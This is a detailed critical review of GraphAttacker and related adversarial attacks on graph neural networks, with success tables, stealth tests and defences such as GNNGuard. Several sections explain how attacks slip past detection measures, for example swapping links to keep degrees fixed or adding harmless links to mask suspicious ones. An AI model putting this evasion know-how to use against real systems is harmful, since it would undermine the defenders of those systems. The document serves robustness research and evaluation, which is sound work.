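For node classification, Chen and colleagues compared GraphAttacker with Nettack, DICE and four other attacks:

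- GF-Attack, which Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, introduced, needs neither labels nor the victim's predictions. It treats a GNN as a filter that smooths features across links, and it looks for changes that make the filter's output harder to approximate with a few dominant patterns.
- GUA comes from Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*. It finds a few "anchor" nodes once for the whole graph. To attack any target, it adds the target's missing links to the anchors and removes the existing ones.
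- IG-JSMA, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, ranks changes by an average of gradients instead of a single gradient.
- SGA, from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), saves computation by calculating gradients only on a small subgraph around the target.

IG-JSMA addresses the problem with discrete links by averaging the slope over the whole range of link strengths. In the earlier example with three accounts, the slope of the result for $a$ is −1.79 when the link to $c$ has strength 0, −1.01 at one half and −0.66 at full strength. The average is −1.07, exactly the true change, from 1 to −0.07. In a full graph, many links vary at once and the average is only an approximation, but with 20 steps Wu and colleagues got scores consistent with those from deleting links one at a time.

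The link prediction baselines are DICE and the iterative gradient attack (IGA). *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2018) introduced IGA, which computes the gradient of a trained link predictor's error, flips the link with the largest usable gradient, and repeats.

Chen and colleagues include no baseline for graph classification because, they explain, most existing attacks on this task either poison the training data or work only on hierarchical pooling models, which merge nodes into groups before they classify the graph. But their victim model, DiffPool, uses hierarchical pooling, so they could have compared GraphAttacker with the second kind of attack. RL-S2V, which Dai and colleagues had tested on graph classification in 2018, would also have been a natural comparison.

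DiffPool uses one GCN to compute node representations and a second to assign nodes to clusters. It merges each cluster into a single node, runs another GCN on the smaller graph and outputs a class. For node classification, the main victim is a two-layer GCN. For link prediction, it is a graph autoencoder (GAE). The GAE uses a two-layer GCN to give each node $i$ a representation $z_i$, and the probability of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $S(z_i \cdot z_j)$, where $S$ is the sigmoid function.

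Chen and colleagues also tested three models that learn without labels. DeepWalk and node2vec use random walks, while LINE learns from which nodes are linked or share neighbours.

### Node classification

The main experiments used direct attacks that changed only links. The figures here are for the least restricted version of GraphAttacker, which can modify up to 5% of the links and has no other stealth limit. Each cell gives the success rate against a GCN and the average number of modified links.

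| Network | GraphAttacker | IG-JSMA | SGA | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.41%, 6.09 | 97.64%, 4.79 | 94.74%, 5.61 | 91.04%, 6.09 |
| Citeseer | 98.53%, 5.71 | 97.16%, 3.85 | 92.79%, 4.16 | 86.01%, 6.88 |
| Pubmed | 98.62%, 6.42 | 98.33%, 5.23 | 95.43%, 4.52 | 82.14%, 8.14 |
| Political blogs | 89.99%, 8.62 | 89.14%, 6.42 | 86.68%, 6.87 | 82.97%, 11.89 |

GraphAttacker has the highest average success rate on every network, but its lead over IG-JSMA is too small to mean much. On Cora, the 95% confidence intervals are 96.8–100% for GraphAttacker and 96.1–99.2% for IG-JSMA, and the 0.77-point gap is about one paper out of 140. The intervals overlap on the other three networks too.

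The difference in modified links is clearer, with IG-JSMA changing fewer. On Cora, the confidence interval for links changed per target is 5.5 to 6.7 for GraphAttacker and 4.3 to 5.3 for IG-JSMA. The intervals are also separate on Citeseer and the political blogs, but overlap slightly on Pubmed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their altered graphs are usually not optimal, because training stops at the first one that succeeds within the limits.

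The success rates don't account for the weaker baselines' handicaps. GF-Attack, which has no access to the target model's predictions, reached 80.67% on Cora and 19.89% on the political blogs dataset, always with 20 links. GUA reached 84.68% on Cora with a single set of anchor nodes for all targets, while GraphAttacker trained separately for each target.

Some of the baseline figures are also hard to reconcile with their sources. Chen and colleagues write that they used the original authors' results where possible and otherwise ran the released code. Wu and colleagues reported that IG-JSMA left none of 100 random nodes on Cora correctly classified, and 1% on the political blogs, which corresponds to success rates of 100% and 99%. Both rates are higher than GraphAttacker's on the same networks. Zang and colleagues reported 85.80% for GUA against DeepWalk on Cora, but Chen and colleagues list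 69.41% in their comparison.

Differences in method may explain much of this. Wu and colleagues retrained the victim model on each altered graph, whereas GraphAttacker's main test is an evasion attack on a model that is already trained. The choice of targets also matters. In Zang and colleagues' experiments on Cora, the nodes that GUA misled averaged 4.29 links, while those it failed to mislead averaged 7.08.

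*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* compares seven attacks under the same procedure, with tuned victim models, several random data splits and some targets chosen for being well connected. When the attacks could change only one link on Cora, Nettack misled a GCN on 29.6% of targets and SGA on 26.3%, while a simple rule based on degrees and features reached 13.2%. Retraining the victim raised Nettack's rate slightly, to 33.5%. The low rates mostly reflect the one-link budget, but attacks that all look nearly perfect with six links differ widely with one. The benchmark does not include GraphAttacker, so there is no comparable figure for it.

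### Which parts of GraphAttacker matter

Chen and colleagues first tested what the discriminators contribute by running an ordinary GAN, using the code from Goodfellow and colleagues, and rounding its output to 0 or 1. It misled the GCN on fewer than 10% of targets while changing a very large number of links. The comparison is weak because it replaces GraphAttacker's generator as well as removing the attack discriminator.

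When the attack discriminator provided no updates, training the similarity discriminator more lowered both the success rate and the number of modified links. The generator was not rewarded for misleading the GCN in this setting, so its successes probably came from errors in reconstructing the graph, which became fewer as it learned to copy the graph more accurately.

Chen and colleagues then fixed the similarity discriminator at 10 updates per round and increased the number of attack updates. The attack succeeded more often, and with 10 attack updates it worked well while modifying fewer than 10 links. Training longer raised success slightly on the political blogs but modified many more links. However, each attack update in GraphAttacker's algorithm trains both the generator and the attack discriminator, so the improvement could come from a better attack discriminator, more generator training,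 or both.

A much simpler component turned out to be essential. Without the randomly chosen nodes from other classes that Chen and colleagues add to each subgraph, success fell sharply:

| Network | With added nodes | Without added nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.41% | 64.73% |
| Citeseer | 98.53% | 68.47% |
| Pubmed | 98.62% | 64.67% |
| Political blogs | 89.99% | 65.14% |

Much of GraphAttacker's success thus depends on having suitable nodes to link to, which Nettack gets by considering every node in the graph. The Pubmed results in this comparison probably contain a copying error. The average numbers of modified links and features are identical to two decimal places with and without the added nodes, even though the success rates differ by 34 points.

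Of the three attack scales, direct attacks had the highest success and modified the fewest links. Unlimited attacks came second and indirect attacks third, and both got worse as they were allowed to change links further from the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that changes to distant links work in the subgraph but lose their effect in the full graph.

An unlimited attack may make every change that a direct attack may make, so the best unlimited attack on the same subgraph is at least as good as the best direct one. GraphAttacker does worse with unlimited attacks because it fails to find the best one among the many more options, not because the GCN is more robust to them.

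### Changing features instead of links

Attacks on features alone were much less successful. Chen and colleagues write that they reached less than 50%, but their results range from 49.29% on Cora to 65.30% on the political blogs, and only Cora is below 50%. The political blogs have no original features, so Wu and colleagues gave each blog an artificial feature of its own. If Chen and colleagues did the same, their feature attack on this network altered identifiers that don't correspond to anything a blogger could change.

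Hybrid attacks had the highest success rate on all four networks, but the gain on the citation networks was at most 0.23 percentage points. On Cora, the hybrid attack made more than three times as many changes per target as the structure attack (5.79 links and 13.93 features, compared with 6.09 links) for almost the same success rate. The improvement was clear only on the political blogs, where the success rate rose from 89.99% to 93.84%.

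Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of feature attacks to the citation networks, where most features are 0 and the links therefore carry more information. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the GCN, in which a new link mixes all of the new neighbour's features into the target's representation, while a feature attack changes only one feature at a time, and other neighbours can mask the change. Both explanations fit the citation networks, but graph classification provides a better test of them.

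### Graph classification

The graphs in the graph classification task are small enough for GraphAttacker to generate whole. It used unlimited attacks because no single node is the target. The table gives success rates against DiffPool and, for the structure attack, the number of modified links as a percentage of the links in an average graph.

| Dataset | Average links | Links modified | Relative change | Structure | Feature | Hybrid |
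|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 32.30 | 78.79 | 244% | 78.41% | 18.33% | 87.86% |
| D&D | 715.66 | 678.74 | 95% | 83.92% | 58.42% | 96.14% |
| ENZYMES | 62.14 | 20.82 | 34% | 59.26% | 88.62% | 90.37% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 96.53 | 31.51 | 33% | 82.53% | 36.60% | 87.46% |
| PROTEINS | 72.82 | 22.30 | 31% | 81.17% | 42.49% | 84.32% |
| PROTEINS-full | 72.82 | 21.32 | 29% | 63.42% | 94.88% | 97.62% |

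Hybrid attacks succeeded on 84 to 98% of graphs, but many of the altered graphs have little in common with the originals. On NCI1, the structure attack modified 78.79 links on average, while the average molecule has only 32.30. Even if the attack removed every original link, it would still have to add about 46 to reach that number. The hybrid attack modified 31.80 links, almost as many as in the average molecule.

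Unusually large targets can't explain this. *Maximal Independent Vertex Set applied to Graph Pooling* (2022) gives a standard deviation of 14 for the number of links per molecule in NCI1, so the attacked molecules would have to be more than three standard deviations larger than average for 78.79 changes to be fewer than the original links.

Chen and colleagues incorrectly give D&D an average of 62.14 links, the same as ENZYMES. With 284 nodes, a graph needs at least 283 links to be connected. TU Dortmund's *Benchmark Data Sets for Graph Kernels* gives the average as 715.66, so the ENZYMES figure was probably copied into the wrong row. The other averages agree with those in *TUDataset* (2020). With the wrong number, the structure attack on D&D would seem to modify 11 times as many links as the graph has, when it actually modifies about 95% as many. This percentage is rough because D&D graphs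 vary widely in size, with a standard deviation of 694 links.

Such large changes were possible because the budget grows with the square of the number of nodes. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20% of $N^2$, or about 178 changes for an average NCI1 molecule of 30 atoms. The success rate rose quickly as the limit increased to about 10%, then levelled off. On PROTEINS, a limit of 1%, or about 15 changes, was enough for a success rate of 51.35%.

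Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of GraphAttacker's success comes from its training. Five of the six datasets have only two classes, so randomly changing most of a graph could often change the predicted class, and GraphAttacker had up to 20 tries. Dai and colleagues compared RL-S2V with random changes for this reason, and the same test would be easy to run on NCI1.

PROTEINS and PROTEINS-full come close to a controlled experiment on links and features. They have the same number of graphs and the same average size, but nodes in PROTEINS have only a category, while those in PROTEINS-full have 29 continuous features. The feature attack's success rate rose from 42.49% on PROTEINS to 94.88% on PROTEINS-full, while the structure attack's fell from 81.17% to 63.42%. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that a model is most vulnerable to attacks on whichever input carries more information.

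However, the two feature attacks constrained changes differently. For continuous features, Chen and colleagues replaced the limit on the number of changes with a penalty on their overall size in the training objective. Part of the rise could therefore come from a looser constraint.

### Link prediction

GraphAttacker's link prediction attacks used subgraphs around both ends of the target link and could change any link in those subgraphs. The table shows success rates and the average number of modified links against the GAE, along with IGA's average budget in the original experiments.

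| Network | GraphAttacker | IGA | IGA's average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 64.95%, 53.57 | 61.42%, 45.54 | not tested in 2018 |
| NS | 56.25%, 21.31 | 56.20%, 8.04 | 10.43 |
| Yeast | 68.69%, 73.13 | 69.52%, 46.78 | 59.23 |
| Facebook | 56.99%, 210.61 | 55.84%, 134.97 | 189.79 |

The success rates are similar, with overlapping confidence intervals on all four networks, but GraphAttacker modified more links than IGA on every network, and more than two and a half times as many on NS. Chen, Shi and colleagues set IGA's budget for each target link to the number of other links its two end nodes have. On all three networks where the budget is known, GraphAttacker changed more links on average than IGA's budget allowed for an average target. On Facebook, it changed an average of 210.61 links, which is a small part of the network's 88,234 but more than the number around a typical target.

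Most of the IGA and DICE figures for NS, Yeast and Facebook come from the 2018 paper. All 18 average link counts match it exactly, but some of the success rates don't. In 2018, IGA succeeded on 100% of Facebook targets against both DeepWalk and node2vec, while the GraphAttacker comparison gives 97.66% and 94.14%. GraphAttacker reached 97.54% and 95.86%, so with the 2018 figure it would trail IGA on node2vec instead of leading. Chen and colleagues cite a later journal version of the IGA paper, which may be the source of the different rates.

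Unlimited attacks usually beat direct ones on link prediction, the reverse of the result for node classification. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding links at the two ends is not enough to hide the influence of the surrounding links. The IGA experiments indicate that which attack works better depends on the victim model. Against the GAE on NS, an unlimited attack succeeded on 56.20% of targets, and one that changed links at only one end succeeded on 23.72%. Against DeepWalk, the unlimited attack succeeded on 76.83% and the restricted one on 100%.

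### Why some tasks were harder to attack

Chen and colleagues conclude that node classification is the easiest of the three tasks to attack. The most direct comparison is on Cora, which they used for both node classification and link prediction. GraphAttacker succeeded on 98.41% of targets with 6.09 modified links against the GCN node classifier. Against the GAE link predictor, it succeeded on 64.95% of targets with 53.57 modified links, almost nine times as many.

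GraphAttacker attributes the difference to the decision boundary, which is harder to cross because hiding or inventing a link requires a large change in the predicted probability. This is plausible, but it comes close to restating the result. The paper could have tested this explanation by measuring how far each target's score was from the boundary before the attack and checking whether that distance predicted the number of links needed.

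The results for DeepWalk suggest that the victim model matters as much as the task. Against DeepWalk on Cora, GraphAttacker succeeded on 96.02% of nodes and 95.14% of links, so most of the gap in success disappeared. Link prediction still took about five times as many changes (34.19 compared with 6.47). Chen, Shi and colleagues had already found in 2018 that the GAE was the hardest to mislead of the link predictors they tested.

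One possible reason is the way the GAE is trained. In the IGA experiments, its loss weighted existing links more heavily than absent ones, in proportion to how rare links are. On Cora, missing a real link would then add about 675 times as much to the loss as predicting a false one. This should make the model less likely to miss real links, but it might be easier to make it predict false ones. Separate success rates for hiding and inventing links would show whether this matters.

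For graph classification, Chen and colleagues argue that the attacker has to change more of the graph because the model combines information from all nodes. Pooling can dilute an attack. If a model averages the representations of 30 nodes, changing one of them moves the average by only a thirtieth of that change. In *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a related difficulty, which is that the label belongs to the whole graph but the attacker must decide which individual nodes and links to change. They found that some earlier attacks concentrated their changes around one node or on nodes with many links.

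However, GraphAttacker's results don't establish Chen and colleagues' claim that graph classification is harder "under the same constraints". The budget was 5% of the links for node classification and up to 20% of $N^2$ for graph classification, and the two tasks used different victim models and datasets. The graph classification results may also reflect GraphAttacker's own limits, since it had to generate whole graphs instead of subgraphs. Chen and colleagues found that training time rose sharply with graph size, and Wang and colleagues name this as the main concern about the method.

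### Transfer between models, not between tasks

Chen and colleagues describe GraphAttacker's results against DeepWalk, LINE and node2vec as evidence of strong transferability, though these results cover only transfer between models. On Cora nodes, its success rate was 98.41% against the GCN, 96.02% against DeepWalk and 96.75% against LINE.

GraphAttacker succeeds partly because these models are easy to mislead. On Cora, DICE fooled DeepWalk on 91.84% of nodes without learning anything about the model. The evidence for GraphAttacker is stronger on Pubmed, where it reached 97.74% against DeepWalk, compared with 51.04% for DICE.

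The altered graphs also seem to differ from one victim to the next. Chen and colleagues average the number of modified links over all attacked targets, so one fixed set of altered graphs would give the same average for every model. On Cora, the averages are 6.09 for the GCN, 6.47 for DeepWalk and 6.52 for LINE, and in link prediction they are 53.57 for the GAE and 34.19 for DeepWalk. The attack may have continued until it misled each victim, in which case the attacker needs to query the new victim. Zang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with GUA by finding the anchors on a GCN and reusing them against other models, which still gave 85.80% on Cora for DeepWalk.

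Chen and colleagues did not test graphs altered for one task on another. They could easily have done so on Cora, where they had already trained a node classifier and a link predictor. They could have run the link predictor on each graph that misled the node classifier, counted how many of the target's links it now got wrong, and compared this with the effect of the same number of random changes.

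Attacks might transfer better from link prediction to node classification than the reverse. Changing about six links is usually enough to alter a paper's predicted class, far fewer than the link attack typically needed, so graphs made to attack node classification might leave most link predictions intact. A link prediction attack that modifies more than 50 links around two papers could easily change their predicted classes as a side effect.

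## GraphAttacker: stealth constraints and performance against defences

GraphAttacker achieves its highest success rates when the attack budget is its only stealth limit. Chen and colleagues also tested versions that had to pass a degree test and stay within a similarity limit, and they ran the attack against three defences. They applied all the limits to the finished graph, explaining that a penalty in the training loss could not guarantee that a graph stays within them.

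### Budget and degree test

For node classification, the attack must change fewer than 5% of the network's links. Cora has 5,427 links by Chen and colleagues' count, so an attack on a single paper may change up to 271 of them, although the average paper has only four links. Nettack's rule, the target's degree plus two, would allow about six changes for an average paper. In a direct attack, each change adds or removes a link between the target and one other node in the subgraph, so the attack cannot reach the limit unless the subgraph has more than 271 nodes. The attacks on Cora modified 6.09 links on average, so the budget evidently did little to limit them.

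The degree test comes from Nettack. Zügner and colleagues assume that the share of nodes with $d$ links is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a power law, and estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}.$$

The sum runs over the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links. They fit one exponent to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to the degrees of both graphs pooled together. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

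$$\Lambda = 2\left(\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{altered}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\right).$$

$\Lambda$ is 0 when the two graphs have identical degrees, and it grows as they diverge. A significance test at the 5% level would flag a graph only if $\Lambda$ were above 3.84, but Nettack and GraphAttacker accept a graph only if $\Lambda$ is below 0.004. At that threshold, two samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose it because they expected a suspicious analyst to worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms.

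Even so, the test is not very sensitive to an attack on one node, because it depends on the degrees of the whole network. In a network of 2,000 nodes where the target has four links and every other node has three, an attack could link the target to six more nodes. This would more than double the target's degree, but $\Lambda$ would stay below 0.001. In a network of 100 nodes, the same six links would push $\Lambda$ above 0.01, and the attack would fail the test. An attack can also avoid the test entirely by swapping links. Replacing the links $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$ gives all four nodes a new neighbour without changing any degree.

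### The similarity modification ratio

Chen and colleagues introduced the third limit themselves. In the four networks they used for node classification, they found that more than 90% of linked node pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so a link between two dissimilar nodes looks suspicious.

The similarity of nodes $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their representations, $s_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j / (\lVert z_i\rVert \lVert z_j\rVert)$, where the representations come from GraphAttacker's feature extractor. Let $S_i$ be the set of the target's neighbours before the attack and $S'_i$ the set afterwards. The similarity modification ratio (SMR) is the relative fall in the target's average similarity to its neighbours:

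$$\text{SMR}_i = \frac{\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}'_i}{\bar{s}_i}, \qquad \bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i}s_{ij}, \qquad \bar{s}'_i = \frac{1}{|S'_i|}\sum_{j \in S'_i}s'_{ij}.$$

Suppose a target has four neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.90, and the attack adds a fifth with a similarity of 0.70. If the other similarities stay the same, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.86. The ratio is 0.04/0.90, or about 0.044, which is just under the limit of 0.05.

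The published formula gives a different answer because it has the two neighbour counts the wrong way round. It divides the new total by the old number of neighbours and, in the denominator, the old total by the new number. In the example, this gives

$$\frac{3.6/4 - 4.3/4}{3.6/5} \approx -0.24.$$

Adding a neighbour normally raises the total similarity, so this version would be negative for most attacks that only add links, and those attacks would all pass. Chen and colleagues describe the ratio in words as a comparison of averages, so the swapped counts are probably a misprint.

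Even the corrected formula does not limit a rise in similarity. If the average goes up from 0.50 to 0.90, the ratio is −0.8, which is below the 0.05 limit. Taking the absolute value would fix this. The change would rarely matter for targets whose average is already close to 1, but it would matter for isolated nodes. On the political blogs, Chen and colleagues plot isolated nodes with an average similarity of 0, and the similarity-limited attack linked these to very similar nodes. The ratio is undefined for these nodes because its denominator is 0, but their average rose as far as it could, so the experiments evidently allowed rises. Chen and colleagues argue that the new links hide these nodes better among normal ones. That may be true if the defender has only the current graph, but a defender with an earlier copy would notice that an isolated blog had acquired links.

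An attacker can also offset a suspicious link with harmless ones. If the fifth neighbour in the example had a similarity of only 0.30, the average would fall to 0.78 and the ratio would be 0.133, well over the limit. Adding three more neighbours with a similarity of 1 would bring the average back to 0.86 and the ratio down to 0.042 without removing the suspicious link. A budget of 271 changes easily allows these three additions.

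A subtler problem is that the similarities after the attack come from the altered graph, where the GCN has already mixed each node's features with those of its new neighbours. If a link joins two isolated nodes with completely different features, each node's representation becomes half its own features and half the other's. The link alone therefore makes their representations identical, with a similarity of 1.

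### What the limits cost

The table gives the success rate against a GCN and the average number of modified links as Chen and colleagues added limits.

| Network | Budget only | Budget and degree test | All three limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.41%, 6.09 | 92.43%, 5.47 | 78.26%, 4.39 |
| Citeseer | 98.53%, 5.71 | 95.87%, 4.04 | 81.12%, 4.29 |
| Pubmed | 98.62%, 6.42 | 97.41%, 5.67 | 66.41%, 5.11 |
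| Political blogs | 89.99%, 8.62 | 83.33%, 7.25 | 51.28%, 6.38 |

The degree test lowers the attack's performance by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the similarity limit lowers it by another 14 to 32. However, when Chen and colleagues apply the similarity limit, they also change the candidate nodes, adding nodes to the subgraph whose similarity to the target is above 0.9 instead of random nodes from other classes. GraphAttacker depends heavily on which nodes it can link to, so some of the drop may come from the different candidates. Applying the similarity limit to the original candidates would separate the two effects.

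Two nodes can be very similar and still belong to different classes. Suppose each node's representation has two numbers, one for each class. A target at (0.55, 0.45) and a neighbour at (0.45, 0.55) are on opposite sides of the class boundary, but their similarity is 0.98. For nodes the model classifies confidently, such as (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), the similarity is only 0.10. The similarity-limited attack therefore works best on targets near the boundary. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the sharp drop on the political blogs, where few nodes closely resemble nodes of the other class.

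With the degree test, GraphAttacker no longer leads the other attacks on every network. SGA, which Chen and colleagues list as using the same test, does better than GraphAttacker on Cora (94.74%) and the political blogs (86.68%) but worse on Citeseer and Pubmed.

The stricter versions usually modify fewer links. One possible reason is that training stops at the first successful attack, which often changes more links than necessary when the limits are loose. Another is that the hardest targets need many changes, so attacks on them fail under strict limits, which would lower the average number of modified links if it covers only successful attacks.

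Chen and colleagues also plotted the targets' average similarities before and after each attack. Nettack, GF-Attack and the degree-limited GraphAttacker changed the distribution noticeably, while the similarity-limited version largely preserved it. This is weak evidence of stealth, because the similarity-limited version rejects any graph that lowers the average similarity too much.

The limits similarly reduced attack success in link prediction. Against the GAE on Cora, success fell from 64.95% to 58.76% with the degree test and 48.06% with all three limits. On the co-authorship network, the average number of modified links fell from 21.31 to 5.24, while success fell from 56.25% to 40.21%. There are no corresponding results for graph classification. The ratio is calculated using an average over a target node's neighbours, and an attack on a whole graph has no target node. The largest alterations,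 such as those to the NCI1 molecules, were therefore subject to the weakest stealth limits.

### Three defences

Chen and colleagues tested three defences on node classification. They used two versions of GraphAttacker. The diverse version combines different attack strategies and scales, while the similarity-limited version makes only direct attacks. The success rates on Cora were:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | GNNGuard | Robust training |
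|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAttacker, diverse | 98.41% | 66.43% | 54.07% | 66.43% |
| GraphAttacker, similarity-limited | 78.26% | 53.74% | 68.46% | 41.50% |
| IG-JSMA | 97.64% | 32.67% | 24.54% | 69.42% |
| SGA | 94.74% | 46.15% | 43.96% | 62.67% |
| Nettack | 91.04% | 36.51% | 29.43% | 61.04% |
| GUA | 84.68% | 12.41% | 28.43% | 38.67% |
| GF-Attack | 80.67% | 29.29% | 26.74% | 31.49% |
| DICE | 52.36% | 34.24% | 14.22% | 26.61% |

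The two 66.43% figures have different confidence intervals, so the match may be a coincidence. Without a defence, the diverse version has the same rate as the earlier attack that changed only links, so Chen and colleagues probably reused the figure.

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify attacked graphs correctly by including them in its training data. For each attack, Chen and colleagues generated ten altered examples per target, mixed them with the original and retrained the GCN. They then attacked the retrained GCN with new examples from the same attack.

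The diverse GraphAttacker had the highest success rate on all four networks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its changes, since a model trained on one kind of change may not withstand another. GUA, which uses a fixed set of anchor nodes, fits this explanation well, as its success rate on Cora fell from 84.68% to 12.41%.

The similarity-limited version fits this explanation less well. Although it uses only direct attacks, it kept 69% of its original success rate on Cora, compared with 68% for the diverse version. It also kept a larger share than the diverse version on the political blogs, but a smaller share on Citeseer and Pubmed. Variety may help, but much of GraphAttacker's advantage could also come from something else, such as its 20 attempts per target.

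The results also do not show whether GraphAttacker is useful to defenders, which was one of Chen and colleagues' reasons for building it. Because a defender does not know which attack to expect, researchers could test this by training a GCN on GraphAttacker's varied examples and then attacking it with a different method, such as Nettack or SGA.

**GNNGuard.** Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, start from the observation that the most damaging attacks tend to link nodes with different features and classes. Their defence modifies a GNN so that dissimilar neighbours have less influence. In each layer, it computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between node $u$ and each neighbour $v$, and gives the neighbour the weight

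$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w}s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of neighbours with a similarity other than zero. The node's own weight is $1/(N_u+1)$. A small learned function of $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ then decides whether to remove the link altogether. Finally, GNNGuard blends the weights with those from the previous layer, so that the graph does not change too abruptly from one layer to the next.

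In the example with four neighbours at 0.90, a fifth neighbour with a similarity of 0.10 would get a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.20 for each of the others. GNNGuard would remove nearly all of its influence even without removing the link. A fifth neighbour with a similarity of 0.70, which the similarity modification ratio barely allows, would get 0.14, compared with 0.17 for each of the others.

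This explains why the similarity-limited GraphAttacker did best against GNNGuard on Cora, at 68.46% compared with 54.07% for the diverse version. It also led clearly on Citeseer and Pubmed, but on the political blogs the two versions were too close to separate (44.43% and 42.67%). On Cora, GNNGuard reduced IG-JSMA, which has no similarity limit, from 97.64% to 24.54%, and the similarity-limited GraphAttacker by about 10 points. The two similarity measures do not match exactly, since GNNGuard can compare the original features before the GNN mixes them, while GraphAttacker compares the representations afterwards.

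Zhang and Zitnik designed GNNGuard for poisoning attacks, while GraphAttacker's main experiments use evasion attacks. If Chen and colleagues also used evasion against GNNGuard, it could still reduce the weights of dissimilar neighbours, but it would have had no fake links to learn from during training.

**Robust training.** The third defence widens the margin by which a model prefers the correct class. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, study models that first compute class scores $H$ for each node from its own features, and then average the scores over the graph. The weights $\pi(t)$ for a target $t$ come from personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits each node if it keeps jumping back to $t$. The worst-case margin between the true class $y$ and another class $c$ is

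$$m^*_{y,c}(t) = \min_{\tilde{G}}\ \pi_{\tilde{G}}(t)^{T}\left(H_{:,y} - H_{:,c}\right),$$

where $\tilde{G}$ ranges over every graph the attacker may produce. If this is positive for all wrong classes, no permitted change can alter the prediction, and the node is certifiably robust. When the only limit is on the number of changes at each node, an efficient algorithm finds the exact minimum. With a limit on the total number of changes as well, the problem becomes NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound. Robust training uses these margins in the loss to increase the number of certifiably robust nodes.

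Under this defence, IG-JSMA led on Cora, Citeseer and the political blogs, and SGA led narrowly on Pubmed. Chen and colleagues suggest that IG-JSMA does well because it searches for the changes with the largest effect on the model. A wide margin makes any weak change less likely to succeed, whether or not it looks suspicious. That would also explain why the similarity-limited GraphAttacker, whose changes have to be mild, fell to 41.50% on Cora although it had done best against GNNGuard.

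It is unclear how much of this protection carries over to an ordinary GCN. Bojchevski and Günnemann's certificates require predictions that depend linearly on the PageRank weights, and a GCN's predictions do not. Chen and colleagues present all their results as attacks on a GCN, but write that they used the released code for robust training. They must have either tested a different victim model or applied the training to a GCN, where its guarantee does not hold.

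### Attacks that know the defence

Chen and colleagues tailored only adversarial training to the attack it faced. For GNNGuard and robust training, they used the released code with its suggested settings. They also did not adapt most of the attacks to the defences, except for the similarity-limited GraphAttacker, whose limit happens to target the property that GNNGuard relies on.

This makes GNNGuard look stronger than it is. Every graph that the similarity-limited version produces would also be within the diverse version's looser limits, so the diverse version could have reached at least 68.46% on Cora, instead of 54.07%, if it had searched for graphs that mislead GNNGuard. The low figures for IG-JSMA and Nettack also overstate GNNGuard's strength, since an attacker could restrict both to links between similar nodes.

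Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that this problem is widespread. They categorised 49 defences and designed custom attacks for seven of the most popular, including GNNGuard. The attacks used full knowledge of the model and its defence. All seven defences were less robust than their original papers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN. Researchers often find a property that distinguishes the links added by one attack, such as low similarity, and build a filter based on it. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose links that pass it.

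GraphAttacker could adapt more generally by using the defended model as its attack discriminator. But GNNGuard's removal of links, like rounding, would not give the generator a useful gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend switching off such filters while computing gradients and restoring the full defence for the final test. They left out defences based on robust training, so their results do not show how well an adapted attack would work against those defences.

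### How easily an attack can pass the stealth tests

*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined four common measures of how noticeable an attack is. One is the type of degree test that Nettack and GraphAttacker use. The other three use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They apply it to nodes' degrees, feature similarity to their neighbours, and clustering coefficients (the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked). *Structack* (2021) had proposed checking degrees and clustering because its attack links poorly connected nodes that share few neighbours, which should disturb both.

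Jo and colleagues first created ordinary attacks on Cora with projected gradient descent (PGD), which lets links vary between 0 and 1 during the search and keeps the total change within a budget. They then made an adaptive version for each measure. If the budget was 200 links, for example, the adaptive attack would:

1. Use PGD to find 800 candidate links, ignoring stealth.
2. Add the candidate that keeps the noticeability score lowest.
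3. Repeat the second step until it has added 200 links.

The adaptive attacks cut the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. They lost at most 2 percentage points of attack performance, and became slightly more effective for the clustering measure and the GraphAttacker-style degree test. Many different sets of links are evidently harmful, and an attacker can pick one that leaves the chosen statistic almost unchanged.

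In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues added links gradually. The scores stayed near zero until the added links reached 5 to 12% of the original number. No measure detected a statistically significant change, at the 5% level, until the added links exceeded 10%.

The experiments did not include GraphAttacker, but its budget of 5% of all links is at the bottom of the range where the measures begin to respond. A typical GraphAttacker attack on Cora is far smaller, at about 0.1% of the links. The second experiment is less informative about GraphAttacker's own degree test, because that test's threshold of 0.004 is almost a thousand times stricter than the usual one, and a score that looks like zero when plotted could still be too high. The first experiment is more worrying, since an attacker can lower the score on purpose.

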